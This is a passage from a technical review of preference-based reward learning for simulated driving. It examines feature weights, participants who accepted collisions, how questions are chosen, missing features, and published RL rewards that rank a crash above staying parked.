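The program can represent either preference only by lowering the weight on the other car relative to another weight. In the formulas that Katz and colleagues printed for a version of this simulator, completely overlapping another car for two time steps carries a penalty of 2 × w_other car, ignoring the smaller penalties just before and after. Driving at half speed carries a penalty of 0.25 × w_speed per step. If the two weights are equal, the collision penalty equals the penalty for eight steps at half speed. If w_other car is ten times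 w_speed, it equals the penalty for eighty steps.

The participants compared short clips, so they never had to judge such a long delay. A planner that added up the same reward over a longer drive would still apply the ratio learned from those clips.

The reward has no direct penalty for leaving the road, because none of the four features measures the road's edge. When the ego vehicle overlaps another car in the outermost lane, its lane feature is 1 and its other-car feature is −1. If it were one lane's width further out, off the road, the lane feature would fall to 0.42 and the other-car feature would improve only to −0.82. At that moment, the reward favours the collision unless the weight on the other car is more than about 3.2 times the lane weight. With those formulas, a reward with four equal weights would give the same ranking as the participant who preferred collisions to leaving the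 road.

A car with a low collision weight can still look sensible most of the time. When the next lane is free, changing lanes lowers the reward only slightly, so even a small penalty for hitting the other car may be enough to make the ego vehicle go round it. The weight matters most when every way of avoiding a collision lowers the reward a lot.

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, set up such a case in the same simulator. They rewarded the car for keeping a target speed and added rules about lanes and distance from other cars, either as a penalty subtracted from the reward or as a limit the car mustn't exceed. Then they blocked the road with three vehicles. The car with the penalty tried to drive through them to keep its speed, while the car with the limit stopped. When they changed the goal to pulling over on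 the right, the same penalty was too strong, and the car didn't pull over. They had to retune the penalty for each scene, but not the limit.

One weakness of the limit is that Lindner and colleagues apply it to a weighted total of all the rules, so a car that keeps perfectly to its lane is allowed to get closer to others. Another is that learning the limit took about 1,000 simulated yes-or-no answers with tuned shortcuts, and about 100,000 with a guarantee of correctness, far more than the 150 that each of the ten people gave.

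A limit learned from someone who accepts collisions would allow collisions. The more flexible reward in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem. It replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit curved relationships, so the reward could in principle drop sharply where two cars touch. But the program would learn that drop only from people whose answers showed it. To rule out collisions regardless of the answers, an engineer has to set the limit separately or give safety rules strict priority.

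### Aggressive driving or a harmless picture?

Bıyık and Sadigh suggest that the two participants' answers may reflect a more aggressive driving style. This has some support, because the participant who accepted near-misses did so partly to keep up speed, and the instructions had asked for efficiency as well as safety.

Aggressive drivers usually leave smaller safety margins. Basu and colleagues measured aggressiveness by quantities such as following distance and turning speed. The simulated drivers in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) differ in their preferred lanes, speeds, acceleration and following distances. Even a driver at the aggressive end of all these scales wants to avoid collisions.

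A person who calls a collision a near-miss may also believe that the cars didn't touch. They would then have accepted a tight gap, and their only mistake would be misreading the picture. The program can't detect this mistake because it calculates ψ from the cars' simulated positions. If those positions overlap, it treats the answer as a judgement about a collision, whatever the person thought they saw.

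Aggression is an even poorer explanation for the participant who preferred collisions to leaving the road, since that choice needn't make the car any faster. A simpler explanation is that the participant may have had to choose between two bad clips. The program built its pool of questions from random steering and acceleration, so many clips would have shown bad driving, and a question could pair a crash with a drive off the road. Choosing the crash would show only that the participant thought it was the less bad of the two, not that they would accept a crash if a safe trajectory were available.

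The choice may even have been a considered judgement. Whether a car should hit another vehicle or leave the road depends on its speed, which affects how bad the collision would be, and on what lies beside the road, such as a soft verge or a ravine. The simulator's picture doesn't show enough for a person to decide.

The animation also makes collisions look harmless. The other car follows a fixed trajectory, so it keeps going after the cars overlap. There is no noise and nobody gets hurt. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other eight participants watched the same kind of animation and ended up with weights that Bıyık and Sadigh considered natural. At most, the animation makes it easier for some people to overlook a collision or treat it as a minor fault.

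The program was also less certain about these two participants' weights than about the others'. A consistently aggressive person should be about as easy to learn from as a consistently cautious one, so the extra uncertainty suggests that their answers didn't fit a single set of weights well, as one would expect from people who sometimes misread the picture. This is only weak evidence, though, because Bıyık and Sadigh show the two participants in one plot, and if they pooled the data, any difference between the two would widen the spread.

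The more likely explanation for the near-misses seems to be that participants misread the animation. When they preferred a collision to leaving the road, it seems more likely that they were forced to choose between two bad trajectories. Marking every overlap in the animation and repeating the questions would have been an easy way to check. Participants who changed their answers would probably have misread the animation the first time.

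Even a considered answer wouldn't settle how the car should drive, because its driving also affects the people in the other vehicle. Bıyık and Sadigh propose sending batches to many people at once to learn what a population prefers. Pooling the answers would reduce the influence of unusual views about collisions, but those views could still lower the collision weight.

### The journal version and a later driving study

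The 2024 journal version reports the same driving study with the same ten people, and it again suggests that the two unusual participants may be more aggressive drivers. The researchers had since given up volume removal because of the flaws found in the 2019 work, so the paper's new simulations score questions by information gain. The human driving results still come from questions chosen by volume removal.

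In the new simulations, batching still cuts the time needed to choose each driving question from 36.4 seconds to about 3 seconds.

The journal version also introduces a better way to fill the batch, based on a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours varied sets. It gives each possible batch a value that rises with the scores of its questions and falls as they become more alike. For two questions with equal scores, the value is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity:

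s = exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets how close two questions must be to count as similar. With σ = 1, questions 1 and 2 from the earlier example have a similarity of 0.975, which gives a value of about 0.05. Questions 1 and 3 have a similarity of almost 0 and a value of almost 1. The program builds the batch one question at a time, always adding the one that gives the highest value.

Bıyık and colleagues tested this method with 100 random weight vectors and simulated respondents who made no mistakes. Over 60 driving questions, it learned the weights faster than successive elimination (p < 0.005). Faster learning would not help with the two unusual participants, because the program would only arrive sooner at weights that allow collisions.

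Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), describes another driving study with ten people, this time with a separate reward feature for closeness to the road's edge. The participants differed widely in how much they cared about the lane centre and the road's edge, but their weights for speed and collision avoidance were very similar.

This is weaker evidence of agreement about collisions than it appears, because the program started from the same weights for each person, which makes the results more alike. The researchers used these weights, learned from 50 earlier questions, because they better represented legally correct driving. To test each person's learned weights, the researchers also compared the resulting driving with driving based on randomly altered weights. They constrained the altered weights for avoiding collisions and staying on the road,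 to try to keep the driving legal.

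## What the list of features leaves out

In all of these studies, an engineer had already chosen the features and written a formula for each, so people's answers could change only the weights. If a person prefers a trajectory for a reason that none of the formulas measures, the program has no weight for that reason.

The lane feature doesn't distinguish the line between two lanes from the edge of the road. A car driving along either one is the same distance from the centre of a lane, so its lane feature is 0.81. Suppose a person compares these two trajectories, with equal speeds and headings and no other car nearby. All four features are equal, so every set of weights gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The program would learn nothing from the person's answers, even if they rejected the road's edge a hundred times in a row.

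A missing feature does more harm when it is correlated with a listed one. Suppose someone always prefers the ego vehicle to drop in behind a merging car rather than pull ahead. Dropping in behind usually means driving more slowly, so the program will fit the person's answers by giving speed a low weight. The ego vehicle will then slow down too readily when nobody is merging, for instance to sit slightly closer to the lane centre.

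### A feature learned from the answers

Katz and colleagues kept the four hand-written features and added a fifth, the output of a small neural network:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅φ₅

The network learns φ₅ from the same comparisons that set the weights, so nobody has to say in advance what it should measure.

Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen comparisons. Katz and colleagues used 70 of each person's answers for training and 30 for validation, to guard against overfitting. Each driver then answered a standard set of 75 test comparisons. The learned feature improved the reward's predictions of these answers by 2 to 21 percent for every driver except participant 3.

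At the bottom of that range, the gain is one or two answers out of 75, which could easily be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the consistency across people. If the extra feature made no difference and each person's result were a coin toss, at least 14 of the 15 would improve in only about one in 2,000 studies.

Katz and colleagues also found that the network's learned feature peaked sharply where the car pointed straight along the road, and that it encoded avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The hand-written formulas handle all three poorly. The heading feature, sin θ, is almost flat near its maximum, so a car pointing 10 degrees off the road's direction loses only 0.015. At 15 metres per second, that car would cross a 3.5-metre lane in about 1.3 seconds. The collision feature gives most of its crash penalty when another car is in the next lane, and no feature in the list represents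 the road's edge.

At first the learned feature gave the same value whether the other car was ahead of the ego vehicle or behind it, because none of the network's four inputs distinguished the two cases. The hand-written collision feature has the same symmetry, since it squares the gap along the road and so loses the sign. More comparisons would not have helped the network, because it can't learn a distinction that is absent from its inputs. Katz and colleagues added a fifth input that broke the symmetry. With a learned feature, the engineer no longer writes the formula but still has to choose its inputs.

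These additions all seem to reflect preferences that most drivers share. Almost everyone wants a car to stay on the road, and three years earlier *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* had included hand-written features for the road's edge and for reversing. Much of the improvement in prediction probably came from fixing formulas that were wrong for everybody. Researchers could check this by using the feature learned from one driver's answers to predict another driver's answers. If it did about as well as the second driver's own feature, an engineer could add it to the shared list.

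The Gaussian processes mentioned earlier loosen the formula in a different way. Someone still has to design the features, but the reward can peak at a middling value of a feature. A weighted sum can only favor the highest or lowest value, unless an engineer builds the preference for a middling value into the feature itself, as the speed formula does with −(v − 1)². In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested the method on driving only with simulated respondents. In their user study, ten people taught a robot arm which targets to hit in mini-golf. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of their answers, against 62% for a weighted sum.

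### Why nearly everyone got the same trajectory

When Katz and colleagues used only the hand-written features, they computed almost the same optimal trajectory for nearly every driver. They note that Sadigh and colleagues had also found that the rewards learned from different people were similar. The features' formulas would produce much of this similarity even if people disagreed about driving, so it doesn't establish that they largely agree.

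Each formula fixes an ideal: the lane centre, full speed, a straight heading, and plenty of distance from the other car. The weights matter only when the car can't have all of these at once. Suppose a car merges in front of the ego vehicle, the next lane is free, and the planner has three options, with features averaged over the trajectory:

| Trajectory | Lane | Speed | Heading | Other car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
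| Change lanes at full speed | 0.97 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.05 |
| Stay in lane and slow down | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Stay in lane at full speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 |

If the weights for speed, heading and the other car are all 1, changing lanes has the highest reward for any lane weight from 0 up to 8. So someone who doesn't care about lanes and someone who cares seven times as much about lanes as about speed get the same trajectory.

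Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, measured this effect in the same simulator. They drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with the weights of a simulated person. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over the range. They also computed the best trajectory for each vector and measured how much lower the simulated person would rate it than the person's own best trajectory. These rating gaps fell into a few clusters, because large regions of the weight space led to much the same trajectory.

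A further test used 40 simulated people, with 200 estimates of each one's weights, and five new scenes made by moving the other car. Error in the new scenes had a correlation of 0.92 with trajectory error in the original scene, but only 0.28 with weight error. So learning slightly wrong weights may do little harm, at least when the new scenes resemble the old ones. With a longer list of features that included acceleration and minimum distance to the other car, the correlation for trajectories fell to 0.80. The simulated people cared only about features on the list, so the test doesn't measure the harm done by a missing feature.

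A longer list also makes the weights harder to learn. With the extra features, neither method that Wilde and colleagues compared made much progress on the weights in ten questions. Choosing questions by regret still brought most runs close to the best trajectory, while choosing them by information gain mostly stalled after the sixth question.

Once Katz and colleagues added the learned feature, the results differed from driver to driver. The four formulas may have missed real differences between people. But two networks trained on only 70 answers each would probably differ somewhere even if the same person had supplied both sets, so different results alone aren't evidence of different tastes. The better predictions on the test questions are stronger evidence that the network had learned something real.

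In the optimal trajectory that Katz and colleagues plot for participant 13, the car begins by reversing, which is odd. The speed formula penalises this heavily: reversing at half speed scores −2.25 per time step, against −1 for standing still. The heading feature doesn't change, because the car still points forwards. Reversing does open a gap to the other car, so it could in principle raise the total reward if that gap had a very heavy weight, or if a learned feature happened to be high there. Perhaps participant 13 would have liked the manoeuvre, but it seems more likely that the planner found a high reward in a region that the participant's answers barely covered. The prediction test couldn't detect this, because it checks which of two given trajectories the reward ranks higher, while a planner searches every trajectory the car could drive.

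### Questions about driving that nobody would choose

The questions put to people can be just as strange. Katz and colleagues show a comparison in which one car crashes repeatedly and the other leaves the road and reverses. A program that chooses questions by information gain can rank such a pair highest.

The four candidate drivers from the earlier example show why. Suppose trajectory E keeps its lane at full speed but overlaps the other car for eight of ten time steps. Trajectory F avoids the other car by leaving the road and backing up for part of the time, which leaves it 4 lower than E on the summed lane feature and 5 lower on speed. Then

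R_E − R_F = 4·w_lane + 5·w_speed − 8·w_other car

The cautious candidate gives F a probability of more than 98%, the hasty one gives E about the same probability, and the lane-minded one gives E 95%. Only the balanced candidate gives neither option a high probability. If all four candidates are equally likely at the start, the question provides 0.58 bits of information on average. The earlier, ordinary question of whether to pass close to the other car at full speed or hang back provides 0.24 bits.

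Information gain is supposed to favour questions that people find easy, but it measures ease by the difference in reward. Two disastrous trajectories can differ greatly in reward even when a person has no settled view of which is worse. If the person chooses one anyway, the program uses that choice as evidence about ordinary driving. This may have happened with the batch-study participant who preferred a collision to leaving the road.

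A pool of trajectories generated from random control inputs contains extreme pairs. In their Gaussian-process study, Bıyık and colleagues observed that most trajectories made this way are dull, with the car moving slightly forwards and backwards. The large feature differences that make a question informative therefore have to come from the wilder trajectories.

To address this, Katz and colleagues show only trajectories that are optimal for some plausible reward. They take the idea from *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019), which used an expert's comparisons to model how aircraft encounter one another. As in maximum-regret querying, the person sees the best trajectory for each of two weight vectors, in effect choosing between two ways of driving.

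Much depends on what counts as "plausible". Wilde and colleagues also showed only optimal trajectories, but they drew weights in every direction, including negative ones, and they point out that a car with a negative heading weight would try not to follow the road. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* was stricter, excluding rewards that encouraged crashing, for instance, and keeping 19. These make 171 pairs, or 6,840 comparisons across the study's 40 traffic scenes, which fits its reported pool of 7,000.

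This filter fixes part of the answer before anyone sees a question. A person who accepts collisions, as two participants in the 2018 batch study seemed to, would never see a trajectory from a reward that favors collisions, and so might never reveal that preference. An engineer may want exactly that in a car, but then the engineer's rule keeps the collision weight high, and high weights across participants would not be evidence that they agree about collisions.

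Using an optimiser to choose which trajectories people compare also hides whatever the feature list leaves out. If no feature distinguishes pulling ahead of a merging car from dropping in behind it, the optimiser does not favour comparisons that include one of each. Both trajectories may cut in front of the other driver, and a person who dislikes this can only pick the one that does it less badly. Random driving would at least occasionally produce a trajectory that drops in behind.

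The same limit affects Katz and colleagues' evidence. Their program chose its questions using only the hand-written features, so it did not select comparisons for how much they would teach the network. They also generated the test trajectories from random weights on those features, so the reported gains apply to trajectories that the four formulas can already produce. The learned feature might help more on kinds of driving that the formulas don't capture, or it might fail badly there because the network saw few examples.

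### Asking which feature drove the choice

A person who has just chosen a trajectory usually knows something about why. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* adds a second question to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the preference. There are seven features to choose from: lane centre, road edge, heading, other cars, speed, a preference for the right-hand lane, and avoiding reverse.

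The answer model assumes that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in reward. For features with non-negative weights,

P(feature i) ∝ exp(β · wᵢ · |difference in feature i|)

where β sets how reliably they name the right one. Take the earlier pair, in which A passes close to the other car at full speed and B hangs back. The summed features differ by 2 on speed and 5 on the other car. For the balanced candidate, speed contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the other car 0.4 × 5 = 2. With β = 1 and four features on offer, this candidate names the other car 61% of the time. The hasty candidate does so only 19% of the time. Choosing B already favours the balanced candidate over the hasty one by about 3 to 1, and giving the other car as the reason raises the odds to about 9 to 1.

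Ten students with at least a year's driving experience answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 with the extra question. The researchers learned one reward from each set, computed the best trajectory under each reward in ten new scenes, and asked the students to choose between the two. The students chose the trajectory from the comparisons with the extra question 74% of the time.

Part of that advantage comes from having more data, since 20 richer questions produce 40 answers. Asking for reasons may also have made the comparisons more reliable. In a pilot with a few people, the researchers estimated how consistently the answers followed the learned reward, and the consistency parameter was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for those with the extra question. At these values, when two trajectories differ by 0.5 in reward, people would choose the better one 69% of the time in plain comparisons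 and 94% of the time with the extra question. The researchers suggest that this difference is partly due to how the program selected the richer questions, because it chose pairs that differed in only a few features, which are probably easier to judge. Bıyık and colleagues (2019) built a comparable preference into their simulations by penalising questions in which several features differed by similar amounts.

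Participants could also skip the question about reasons. In a simulation with one true set of weights, the program assigned those weights a probability of 0.016 after 40 questions when skipping was allowed, compared with 0.012 when it wasn't. When the program also predicted who would skip, the probability fell to 0.003, and the researchers could only guess at the cause.

Feature questions make better use of the list, but they can't add to it. If a student rejected a trajectory because it cut in front of another driver, the closest available answer was probably distance to other cars, and the program would raise that weight in every scene. An option such as "none of these" would be more useful for finding gaps, because if many people chose it for the same pair of trajectories, an engineer could look at the pair and work out what was missing. The researchers acknowledge that the method also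 depends on features people can understand. Participants would struggle to name the output of Katz and colleagues' network as their reason, for example.

### Priorities that change with the traffic

Even with a complete list, one set of weights may not describe a person. A driver who lets one car merge may be held up by it and then refuse the next. A program that assumes fixed weights has to treat one of the two choices as a mistake. In *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019), Basu, Bıyık and colleagues tried to learn two sets of weights for each person, which they call modes, and the rule for switching between them.

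Their questions have three parts. The person first watches a clip that sets the scene, perhaps one in which another car cuts in. They then choose between two ways of continuing, and whichever they pick continues into a second choice. The program assumes that the most recent clip determines which mode the person is in:

P(mode 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·φ(latest clip)))

The vector α records which experiences push the person towards one mode or the other. With five features, the program now has to learn 15 numbers: five weights for each mode and five for the switch.

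In simulation, the method could recover both modes, but it needed many questions. The runs with error-free respondents went up to 600 questions, each with two comparisons, and a run with noisy respondents went up to 2,000. Actively choosing the questions made one mode faster to learn, but the switching rule was still slow to learn.

The user study is the ten-person driving experiment from Bıyık's thesis, described earlier. In the final test, each person watched a clip and then rated five continuations by how much they would like to ride in the car. Two were the optimal trajectories for the two learned modes, two came from altered versions of those modes, and one came from random weights. People rated the trajectories from the learned modes highest, so the method had learned driving that they liked.

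The study did not find two different moods. Each person's modes were nearly the same, with average rewards that differed by only 6% to 12%, and the ratings did not depend significantly on the mode. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving takes up a very small part of the space of possible rewards, so most questions were used to find that part and few were left to learn differences within it. They also doubt that their simulator was realistic enough to make anyone angry.

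Both explanations are plausible, and the simulations support the first. If noisy artificial respondents with two clearly distinct modes needed so many questions, real people whose priorities change more subtly would need at least as many. The study therefore provides little evidence that drivers' priorities stay the same in different traffic.

The priorities may also stay fixed while the features change. Two metres between cars is ample in a traffic jam and alarming on a motorway, yet the driver may care about safety equally in both. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) build this distinction into their method in *Context Matters*. A person compares two situations and says in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from a stove, or says that the two are equal, as they might if the stove is off. A network learns from these answers how to adjust the feature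 to the situation, and ordinary comparisons then set the weights.

The network takes the whole situation as input and has to learn, without being told, that the stove's heat matters. This addresses the kind of problem that Katz and colleagues had with front and back, provided the input contains the relevant information. In simulations, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' method needed up to ten times fewer preference comparisons than methods that learn the effect of context indirectly. That count excludes the answers used for preparation, which numbered 100 for every method in the experiment with a single context-dependent feature. Twelve people also taught the system their own preferences in person. All the tasks involved a robot arm at a table, where one person's preferences can reasonably decide how close the arm comes to the stove. The simulated experiment assumed that this person could say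 which feature the context affects.

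## Published hand-written rewards tested by comparing trajectories

Engineers can also use comparisons to check a reward they have already written. If nearly everyone would call one trajectory better than another, the reward should give it the higher total, which can be checked by calculating both totals, without recruiting participants. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox and colleagues checked rewards from reinforcement learning, in which a program drives in simulation, collects a reward at every time step and adjusts its driving to collect more. They surveyed 19 publications and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its time steps and the conditions that end a drive, so they got the missing details for the others by writing to the researchers.

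### A parked car or a crash

The ordering test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues assume that any reasonable group of people would rather leave the car parked. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards (in the tenth task, collisions seem to have been impossible). Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. Six of the nine are shown here, with a successful drive for comparison:

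| Reward written for | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CARLA driving simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| CIRL, city driving from camera images | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Driving through a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive, driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

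Only the last two put the parked car ahead. (For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that grows with speed. Their later results match −2,342.)

The CARLA reward gives one point per metre. By their account, a collision that wrecks the car subtracts 0.00002 points, equivalent to 0.02 millimetres of progress. The reward still discourages crashing, because a collision ends the drive and the car earns no points for the remaining distance. But a car that crashes halfway scores higher than one that never sets off, which earns no points for distance at all.

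These totals depend on guesses, such as a 1 km route where the researchers gave no length, but their ordering mostly doesn't. Under CIRL's reward, a car at 60 km/h earns 600 points a second. A collision and a second in the oncoming lane together lose it 1,100 points, which it can regain in less than two seconds of driving. In the roundabout, a car loses 50 points by waiting out the 50-second time limit and about 11 by crashing at once. One of the seven failures is less serious because that reward was for a racing game. Without it, six of the eight remaining rewards fail.

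The two rewards that pass do so partly because their simulations have time limits. LeTS-Drive subtracts one point per second and about 2,326 points for a crash at its average speed, which is roughly walking pace. The penalty for waiting behind an obstacle would therefore equal the penalty for crashing after 39 minutes. Under the intersection reward, the two penalties are equal after only 200 seconds. Neither simulation runs that long, but a real car might have to wait longer.

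Rewards learned from comparisons can also fail the test. In the simulator from the earlier studies, a car that drives at full speed for fifty time steps and overlaps another car for two of them scores higher than a car that stays parked, unless the reward weights the other car more than 25 times as heavily as speed.

### Rewarding a way of driving

A program that starts by driving at random rarely reaches its destination, so it learns little from a reward for arriving. Engineers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, which is called reward shaping. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, and two more were arguable. Examples from the 13 include rewards for staying near the lane centre, steering straight and overtaking, and penalties for changing lanes and having the turn signal on.

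Shaping can make good driving score badly. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Knox and colleagues contrast this with a penalty for using fuel, which people actually want to save. Saving fuel can also conflict with safety, as when a car has to accelerate to avoid a collision, but with the right weights the saving would be far too small to change the car's choice. They recommend measuring outcomes and leaving the program to find how to achieve them. By that standard, the lane and heading features in the comparison studies are also shaping.

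Some shaping is provably safe. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, give the standard form, in which the extra reward for each step is

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is any score for how promising a situation is, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the extra rewards add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If Φ rises as the car nears its destination, the car gains points by approaching and loses the same number by turning back, so driving in circles earns no extra points. If the reward added points for approaching but subtracted none for turning back, the car could gain points forever by driving in circles.

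Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used reward shaping. None of the eight separated it from the reward for the task itself or discussed whether it was safe. Only one described any harm from it, a racing car that kept to the middle of the track instead of taking the best line.

Engineers then usually tuned the reward by trial and error. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a weighted sum, trained a program on it, watched the driving, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied. This fits the definition of good driving to one learning program, trained for a certain time in certain scenes. The same reward may produce bad driving when someone trains another program on it, or trains the same program for longer. Knox and colleagues accept adjusting shaping rewards that the engineer keeps separate from the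 true reward, and changing the reward when the engineer has learned something about what people want from watching the driving.

Testing a reward only in difficult scenes can miss its flaws. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a program picked the scenes in which a simulated engineer should check a reward next. One useful scene was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the reward made the automated car crash. A ranking by difficulty would have put this scene low on the list.

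Trial-and-error reward design can also run without an engineer. In *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025), a language-model agent writes the reward terms, and a separate fitness function scores the resulting driving. The ordering test then needs to cover the fitness function too, because if that function scores a crash above staying parked, the agent's search will favor rewards that produce crashes.

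### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank parking above a crash and still approve of reckless driving, because a car that sets off faces only some chance of crashing. To measure this, Knox and colleagues use indifference points. Write G for the total reward of a trajectory, and suppose that a car which sets off arrives safely with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. The indifference point is the p at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

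G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If a reward gives 0 for parking, 10 for success and −90 for a crash, driving and parking have the same expected reward when 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This gives p = 0.9, or nine successes per crash. On a 1 km route, nine full trips plus the half trip that ends in the crash make 9.5 km per collision. With parking at 0, the break-even number of successes per crash is the crash penalty divided by the reward for success.

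The seven rewards that ranked the crash above parking have no indifference point, because they score setting off above staying parked even if every trip ends in a crash. The intersection reward scores driving and parking equally at one collision every 0.11 km, and LeTS-Drive, the strictest of the nine, does so at one every 1.02 km.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated a drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much being over the alcohol limit raises the risk. None of the nine rewards required driving that safe. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would be acceptable, which implies that their estimate for the teenager is about 2,000 km per collision. In the worked example, reaching that standard would require a crash penalty of about 20,000 instead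 of 90.

The comparison is rough because police reports miss many small collisions that a simulator would count, and because the figure for LeTS-Drive assumes a crash at walking pace. At 36 km/h the penalty would be much larger and, with everything else unchanged, the acceptable collision rate would be about one every 45 km, still far more frequent than one every 2,000 km.

The same calculation shows a weakness in EPDMS, even though EPDMS scores a crash as 0. A planner that stands still and loses only its progress points averages 0.69, the same as one that drives perfectly in 69% of scenes and crashes in the rest.

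#### Would a realistic penalty stop the car from learning?

Low crash penalties do have a practical advantage in training. Suppose a program still crashes on one trip in twenty. With a penalty of 90, the average reward per trip is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so the program keeps driving and can improve. With a penalty of 20,000, the average is about −990. Staying parked is then the better choice at its current skill, so the program learns to do that and gets no more practice.

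Knox and colleagues reply that no single lenient penalty would solve this, because the right level depends on how well the program already drives. If it crashes once in twenty trips, parking becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds 190, but if it crashes once in a thousand, the threshold is 9,990. They suggest starting from a program that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalty would then be temporary shaping, and the final program would be trained with the full penalty.

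They didn't test either remedy, and they list a demonstration as future work. *DriveMind* (2025) offers some evidence for the objection. Two programs trained on rewards that only penalised collisions ended up hardly moving, but parking is the best policy when nothing rewards progress, so this result doesn't show that the penalty was too large. A third reward, designed for smooth driving, is a better example because its large safety penalties often made the car too cautious. None of these tests raised the penalty in stages, so they don't show whether that proposed remedy works.

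### Why a correct ranking leaves risk open

Learning from comparisons would not automatically produce a better crash penalty. Even if everyone ranks the three trajectories correctly, with the successful drive first and the crash last, that ranking fits a penalty of 90 million as well as it fits a penalty of 90. On the 1 km route, a penalty of 90 makes a collision every 9.5 km acceptable, while a penalty of 90 million makes one acceptable every 9 million km.

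*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves the general point with a small example. A program can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is the better choice if the win is worth 11, and the safe option is better if the win is worth 9. In both cases, people will rank the win first, the safe option second and the loss last, so even an unlimited number of error-free comparisons of these outcomes can't show whether the program should gamble.

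In principle, people's mistakes can help measure a difference in reward, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference under the logistic answer model. This works for small differences, but with a difference of 90 the model predicts that people will practically never choose the crash, and no study could collect enough answers to distinguish this from a difference of 90 million.

Real mistakes in people's answers would badly mislead the program. Suppose people misread the picture and choose the crash over the parked car once in a hundred answers, and choose the parked car over the successful drive equally often. Under the model, each error rate implies a difference of about 4.6 in reward. The crash penalty then equals the reward for success, and a collision every 1.5 km is acceptable under the learned reward.

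With a weighted sum, the program can also estimate the collision penalty by having people compare a crash with a guaranteed loss of something else, such as time. But someone who would rather wait an hour than crash has shown only that they consider a crash worse than an hour's delay. If they reject the crash in every comparison, their answers set a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. To derive an acceptable risk from these answers, the program must also assume that people weigh a small chance of a crash in strict proportion to its probability.

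#### Questions about gambles

A more direct method is to ask people about the risk itself, such as whether they would rather leave the car parked or send it on a trip with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. Choosing the trip means the crash penalty must be less than 999 times the reward for success, and choosing to park means it must be more. If the acceptable risk could be anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10 million, about five reliable answers would narrow it to within a factor of two.

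Gambles can also reveal other flaws. Knox and colleagues (2021) consider a reward that measures progress as a share of the route. It gives the same average reward to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest. They would much prefer the second taxi. Ranking only the certain outcomes couldn't expose the problem, because the reward correctly places stopping halfway between staying at home and arriving.

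Muslimani and colleagues include gambles in a score for how well a reward matches a person's preferences. The score compares the reward's ranking of outcomes with the person's, pair by pair. Without ties, it is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. In their driving example, a success is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, so a trip with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of crashing is worth 4 and ranks above parking. If a person would rather park than take that trip but otherwise agrees with the reward, the score is 1 on the three certain outcomes. Adding the gamble makes six pairs, with one disagreement, and lowers the score to 0.67.

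In their study, 11 people who work with reinforcement learning chose between rewards for a small game unrelated to driving. With the score available, they picked a reward that produced good play 41% more often. A high score would be less reassuring for a car, because the score weights every pair equally. A reward that ranked a crash above a parked car but ranked the other 99 pairs correctly would score 0.98. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the score from tuning rewards to learning them, so the choice of pairs matters even more.

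It is hard to get reliable answers about gambles. Knox and colleagues say that people struggle to score trajectories in a way that is consistent with utility theory, the mathematics behind indifference points. Psychologists have long known some of the reasons. People tend to give extra weight to outcomes that are guaranteed, and their choices can change when the same risk is described as lives saved instead of lives lost. Most people have no feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, but in this calculation that difference changes the crash penalty tenfold. Video doesn't help much, because each clip shows only one outcome and nobody can watch a million clips.

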